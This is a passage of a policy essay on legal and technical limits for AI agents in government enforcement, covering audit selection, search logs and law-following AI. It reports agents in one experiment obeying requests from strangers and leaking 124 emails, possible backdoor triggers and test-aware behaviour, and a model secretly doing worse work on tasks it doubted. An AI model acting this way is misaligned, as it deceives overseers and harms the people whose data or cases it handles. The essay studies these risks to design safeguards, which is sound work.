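Nearly all of these rules apply to one case at a time. An agency that verifies each match, sends each notice, offers each hearing and keeps each fine proportionate can repeat the process 100 million times without breaking them. Lawmakers rarely needed to cap the number of cases because the agency's payroll already limited it.

People harmed by a whole system can also find it hard to challenge that system in court. In 2024 the IRS began using software that applied risk filters to claims for a pandemic tax credit and issued automated denials. Two firms that prepared such claims sued. In March 2026 an appeals court ruled that they were the wrong parties to bring the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Challenge to IRS Tax Credit Screening Tool Rejected on Appeal* (2026). The court did not decide whether the software was lawful. A business can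 challenge its own denial, but winning would not necessarily change the filters for everyone else. The lawsuit over ICE's requests shows that a challenge to a whole procedure can succeed, though that case depended on a statute with unusually detailed conditions.

One US law, the Paperwork Reduction Act, requires agencies to consider the total burden on the public. An agency that wants to put identical questions to ten or more people must estimate how many hours they will spend answering and get approval from the White House budget office. If the IRS wanted to send all 150 million taxpayers questions that took an hour each to answer, it would have to justify 150 million hours of the public's time.

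The Act exempts investigations of specific people. The IRS would need approval to send one questionnaire to every freelancer in the country. But if an AI agent opened a separate file on each freelancer and wrote each a different letter, the IRS could argue that it needed no approval.

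## Technical and organisational limits

The law permits most of the steps an agency would need to take to go after the web designer who embarrassed the governor, but the agency's software and working methods can restrain it further. Some designs prevent an abuse, while others only make it easier to discover. All of them have drawbacks, and nearly all work only as long as nobody switches them off.

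### Proving how the agency chose

A tax office has good reason to keep its rule for choosing whom to audit secret, because people who knew the rule would adjust their returns to avoid an audit. But then outsiders can't tell whether the office followed the rule or picked people its director dislikes. With cryptography, the office can prove that it followed a rule without revealing the rule.

Suppose a tax office can audit two of ten taxpayers. Its secret rule is to audit the person with the highest deductions relative to income, plus one of the other nine at random.

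In January, before anybody files, the office writes the rule as a computer program and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it, which is a short string of characters. Nobody can work out the program from the string, but if the office later shows the program to a court, the court can check that it is the one the office committed to. The office also commits to a secret number of its own, say 5,281.

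Once the returns are in, the office numbers the taxpayers from 1 to 10 and commits to the returns and the numbering. After the office has committed, someone outside it draws a number in public, as state lotteries do. The number drawn is 46,203. The office adds its own number to get the seed, 51,484, which determines all the program's random choices.

The program picks Taxpayer 4, who has the highest deductions. It then divides the seed by nine, which leaves a remainder of 4. The program counts the other taxpayers from zero, so a remainder of 4 selects Taxpayer 6, and the office audits her too.

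Finally, the office publishes a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that anyone can check by computer. It proves that the committed program, run on the committed returns with this seed, picks Taxpayers 4 and 6, without revealing the rule or anybody's return.

The order of these steps matters if the director wants to audit a particular person, such as Taxpayer 9, the web designer. If the office chose the seed alone, he could rerun the draw until it picked her, which would take nine attempts on average and less than a second. If he could renumber the taxpayers after the public draw, he could move her to the position that was drawn. If he could write the rule after reading the returns, he could base it on something that only her return contains. The commitments prevent all three. He could still guess in January what her return will look like and give extra points to web designers in her postcode.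 Somebody independent would have to read the rule to catch that.

The proof shows that the office followed its rule, but not that the rule is fair. The office could produce a valid proof for a rule that leads to more audits of Black taxpayers. It could also prove some facts about the secret rule, such as that it never uses a taxpayer's race, but this offers little reassurance because a postcode can stand in for race. The proof also doesn't show that the ten returns were the only ones filed. If the office left out an eleventh return from the director's brother, the proof would still be valid, and the brother would have no reason to report the omission.

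An office has to build its system this way from the start, and it can't quietly correct a bad rule later. The proofs are practical for a scoring formula but require far more computation for a large language model, so they are better suited to the selection of cases than to an agent's investigation. An office that investigates everyone doesn't need to select cases for investigation, but it could use the same method to decide which violators to sanction.

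The office could stop publishing proofs at any time, unless a statute invalidated audits that lacked a proof. If it refused to open an envelope, outsiders would know that something was wrong but not what. A court could then assume that the contents would have counted against the office, as it can when someone destroys evidence.

### Limits on searches and open cases

Verifiable selection achieves little if an official can also open a file by typing in a name. An agency can set up its records system to open a file only for a case number that the selection program has issued, unless the person searching by name enters a reason and attaches evidence for it. The system should require evidence because a tip is easier to invent than the email that contained it. The agency would need an exception for people who phone about their own refunds, which could apply once the caller has proved who she is.

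These limits should be built into the database, because an agent's instructions are a weak safeguard. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an experiment in which people asked AI agents they did not own to run commands, transfer files and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most requests and disclosed 124 email records. They refused only when a request looked openly suspicious, such as one for their own configuration files. An official's request for one taxpayer's file would look ordinary, so an agent might grant it even if the official had no right to see the file.

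If the tax office keeps its own database and answers only narrow questions from other agencies, an agent can still ask many of them. If someone's income is below about $1 million, 20 yes-or-no questions are enough to find it to the nearest dollar, because each answer halves the range. The tax office therefore has to limit how many questions agencies ask about each person, as well as what they can ask. These limits make some honest cases take longer and leave some errors uncorrected because nobody saw the full file.

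A log of all searches is useful only if the people it might embarrass can't edit it. The system could send each entry at once to an outside body and publish a cryptographic commitment to the day's log every night, so that later changes could be detected. An auditor that works for the legislature is a better choice for this role than an inspector whose budget the agency's head can cut. The log would be sensitive, since a list of everyone the tax office has looked up would interest blackmailers and journalists. The outside body could keep the names encrypted until it had grounds to open an entry.

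An agency's technicians could remove most of these restrictions in an afternoon by giving one account wider permissions. They could not do it alone if the system also required a key held by the outside body. Restrictions in a statute are harder to remove than those in agency policy, which a president can change by order.

#### A cap on open cases

A legislature could also limit how many cases an agency has open at once. Suppose the cap is 100,000. If cases take four months on average, including any appeal, the agency can open 300,000 a year. If so many people appeal that the average rises to a year, it can open only 100,000. The agency would have a strong reason to send accurate notices, since disputed cases would stay open longer and reduce the number of new cases it could open.

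A cap on the number of open cases is a more useful way to create the deliberate inefficiency that Hartzog and colleagues recommend than a shortage of staff, because the agency can open fewer new cases when people contest existing ones. But the cap also gives the agency a reason to pursue people who give in quickly. A rich taxpayer's lawyers might keep one case open for five years, and in that time the agency could finish 15 four-month cases against people without lawyers. Separate caps for large and small cases would reduce this problem. The legislature would also have to define a case carefully, or the agency might avoid the cap by sending "enquiries" instead of opening cases.

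### A case file that shows what the agent left out

An official who approves an agent's draft needs to see what the taxpayer sent. For the IRS pilot, Contestability found no public answer on whether employees will see the original pages, whether the agency will keep the summaries and a record of the software version, or how anyone would notice an omission.

An agency could cheaply keep a complete file on every case, including the original pages, the agent's instructions, every search it made and every version of its draft. Each finding could link to the page that supports it. At 20 megabytes a case, the 7.5 million cases in the earlier estimate would fill 150 terabytes, which costs a few thousand dollars a month to store. But the agency would also have more private documents to protect from hackers.

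Omissions are harder to record, because an agent that misses a fact can't list it as missing. The software could show the official every page that the draft doesn't cite before she can approve the draft. That would catch an employer's letter that the agent had ignored, but not the omission in the case of the freelancer who went to Florida. Her handwritten note said how much she used her laptop for work and that she had met possible clients. If a draft cited the note for the laptop use but left out the clients, the page would still seem to be covered.

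Two further checks could help. The agency could give the original pages to an agent from another supplier and ask it only for facts in the taxpayer's favour that the summary omits. Or it could send the summary to the freelancer before anyone decides, since she knows what she wrote and would probably notice that her client meetings were missing. This second check requires a letter, takes a couple of weeks and helps only people who read their letters, so an agency would want both.

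Managers can defeat these safeguards by setting workloads too high. An official expected to finish 12 cases an hour will not read 11 pages for each. The system could record which pages she opened and for how long, but officials will reasonably dislike being monitored, and they can leave a page open without reading it.

#### Investigating a sample again

A good file still doesn't show how often the agent is wrong. Jim Clifford of the IRS cited 99% accuracy when describing the pilot, but Contestability points out that the reporting does not explain what the figure measures. If it meant that the software reads 99% of pages correctly, about 10% of eleven-page replies would still contain a misread page.

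An agency can measure an agent's error rate by having people reinvestigate a random sample of closed cases from scratch. These investigators should see the original documents but not the agent's conclusions, which might influence them. The sample has to include cases the agent dropped, or the agency will find only wrongful accusations and no missed violations.

If investigators spent five hours on each of 2,000 cases and found that the agent was wrong in 80, the estimated error rate would be 4%, and the true rate would probably be between 3.1% and 4.9%. Across 7.5 million cases, a 4% error rate would mean 300,000 wrong results. At $186 an hour, the investigations would cost about $1.9 million, roughly 0.5% of the cost of reviewing every case for 15 minutes.

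The sample would include too few cases from small groups to reveal much about them. If one case in a thousand involves someone who works on both sides of a border, the sample would contain only about two such cases, so the agency should sample unusual groups more heavily. It could also put deliberate mistakes into some drafts and count how many its officials catch, provided it removes those drafts before anyone receives a bill.

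An agency that dislikes the results can cancel the exercise and say it needs the investigators elsewhere. The legislature could prevent this by funding an outside auditor to do the work.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

All the limits so far are outside the agent. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building one into it, so that AI agents in sensitive government work would serve their superiors loyally but refuse to break certain laws for them, such as the core of constitutional and criminal law. The paper calls an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get its superiors into trouble.

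O'Keefe and colleagues start from how governments restrain human officials. An official may refuse an unlawful order because she fears prison or a lawsuit, but software has no such fear. They imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner loses his sight. He could sue a human warden, but if the warden is an AI agent, he may have nobody to sue, because the federal civil rights statute applies only to a "person" and the state may be immune.

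*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the proposal to the ordinary law on employees and other agents. That law assumes that people who act for others must still obey the law, so that an employer can't profit by having someone else do the illegal part.

Under the proposal for law-following AI, AI agents would have legal duties but not necessarily any rights. An agency would have to show that its agents follow the law before using them, and courts could set aside regulatory orders issued by agents that would break the law when instructed to. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress fund government agents only if they pass such a test. The idea is still mainly a research programme. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records a first meeting of just over forty scholars.

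For enforcement agencies, the proposal would work best where the law is specific. If a White House aide told the IRS's agent to audit a named person, the agent could refuse and report the aide, which would close the gap in section 7217. An agent could also have rejected ICE's requests that lacked a real address. The IRS's software let them through because it only counted digits.

A law-abiding agent would offer much less protection against an official who abuses a lawful power. The official could ask it to reread seven years of a web designer's tax returns without mentioning that she annoyed the governor. Tax offices are allowed to check returns just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law, so an agent that sees only this request has no reason to refuse. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan similarly worry that IRS agents could pick political opponents for audit without leaving any record of a conscious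 decision. A log of every name search would be a better defence against such abuse than a law-abiding agent.

#### Who says what the law is

An agent that must obey the law could interpret the law itself, but it might reach an eccentric conclusion and apply it to millions of people. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, while ignoring any chance that its boss could bribe the judge. But many rules that bind officials never reach a court. For example, courts usually refuse to review an official's decision to leave a violation alone.

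The president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. If AI agents had to accept these interpretations, a president could make an order acceptable to them by having his lawyers declare it lawful. If Congress let the agents reject them, it might unconstitutionally limit his authority. If courts decided, a single district judge could change the behaviour of every government AI agent in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random.

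O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open how strictly an agent should obey the law. They don't want it to follow literally every law, and they accept that it may sometimes have to act when the law is unclear. If a statute says that the agency "shall" recover every overpayment, a very strict agent might refuse to write off the care worker's £19.80.

#### Testing for obedience to the law

Tests before deployment have to be large. If an agent refuses all 3,000 unlawful orders in a test, the tester can be 95% confident that it would obey fewer than one in 1,000 such orders. But a determined official can keep rewording his order. If each attempt independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed. The system should therefore lock him out after a few refusals and alert somebody.

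O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also warn that an agent might behave better when it is being watched, and that somebody might have trained it to drop its restraints when given a secret phrase. Testing could also delay useful agents, which O'Keefe and colleagues regard as perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal.

#### Refusing in the open

An agent that objects to an order may secretly do worse work instead of refusing openly. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done this on some tasks it had doubts about.

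A benefits agent that behaved this way might search a claimant's records half-heartedly and report that it had found nothing. Nobody would have decided to spare her, even if the result seemed merciful, and nobody could check whether other claimants got the same treatment. The agent might search just as half-heartedly for evidence in favour of someone it disapproved of.

The agency should therefore give its agents an easy way to decline a case, state the reason and pass it to an official. It should also send a copy of each refusal to the outside body that holds the search log, because otherwise the director who gave the order could quietly try another agent. To look for hidden refusals, the agency could submit pairs of invented cases that differ only in one detail, such as the claimant's politics, and compare how much evidence the agent finds in each.

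### Whether an AI company should have a veto

AI companies set their own rules for what customers may do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also covers customers who use its Claude models through a cloud provider or inside another company's product, so an agency can't avoid the policy by hiring a contractor. The company monitors use and can limit, suspend or end a customer's access. Its rules concern how people use the models and don't categorically exclude any line of business. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the new version adds examples based partly on surveillance misuse the company saw over the past year.

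A company can cut off an abusive agency much faster than a court can. But if a benefits office relies on the company's agents, claimants may go unpaid while the company and the office argue.

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or killing without human involvement, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026). The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a security risk. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, Common Dreams reported. A federal judge later called the government's treatment of Anthropic retaliation. A federal tax office that ran its casework on Claude would have been ordered to stop using its agents at once because of a dispute over weapons and surveillance.

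The case against a company veto is that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took roughly this side in March 2026 when he told employees who might have views on particular military operations, "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to a transcript quoted by Techdirt.

Critics reply that a promise to stay within the law means little if the government decides what is lawful. Tech Policy Press' *Defining Moral Reasoning as Supply Chain Risk Threatens America's AI Advantage* argues that the limit hardly constrains an administration that it says routinely breaks the law. Even a government that scrupulously followed the law would have wide discretion. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* argues, for example, that stationing autonomous drones in every country, ready to attack its leader, would not be clearly illegal. Administrative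 law leaves similar discretion, since an agency can lawfully ignore 299 violators and pursue the 300th.

A company should be free to refuse to sell a tool for purposes it finds wrong, just as an official can resign. Ideally, it states its conditions before the sale. Anthropic proposed contract terms that would keep a human in the chain of decisions before a lethal strike, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026). A benefits agency could sign a similar clause that requires an official to approve every adverse decision. Both sides would know the rule, and the company could not change it alone, whereas it can change a policy that it revises every year. But a company that needs government contracts may give way, so the public should not have to depend on it, and the legislature should enact any limit that is important enough.

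A government can also avoid company rules by using an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work. An agency can run a copy on its own computers, where the developer can't monitor it or cut it off, and can retrain it to stop refusing. O'Keefe and colleagues mention computer chips that would run only certified law-following agents, and suggest that Congress could require the government to use them. This requirement might restrain an agency that wanted to ignore Congress, but not a government whose officials controlled the certificates.
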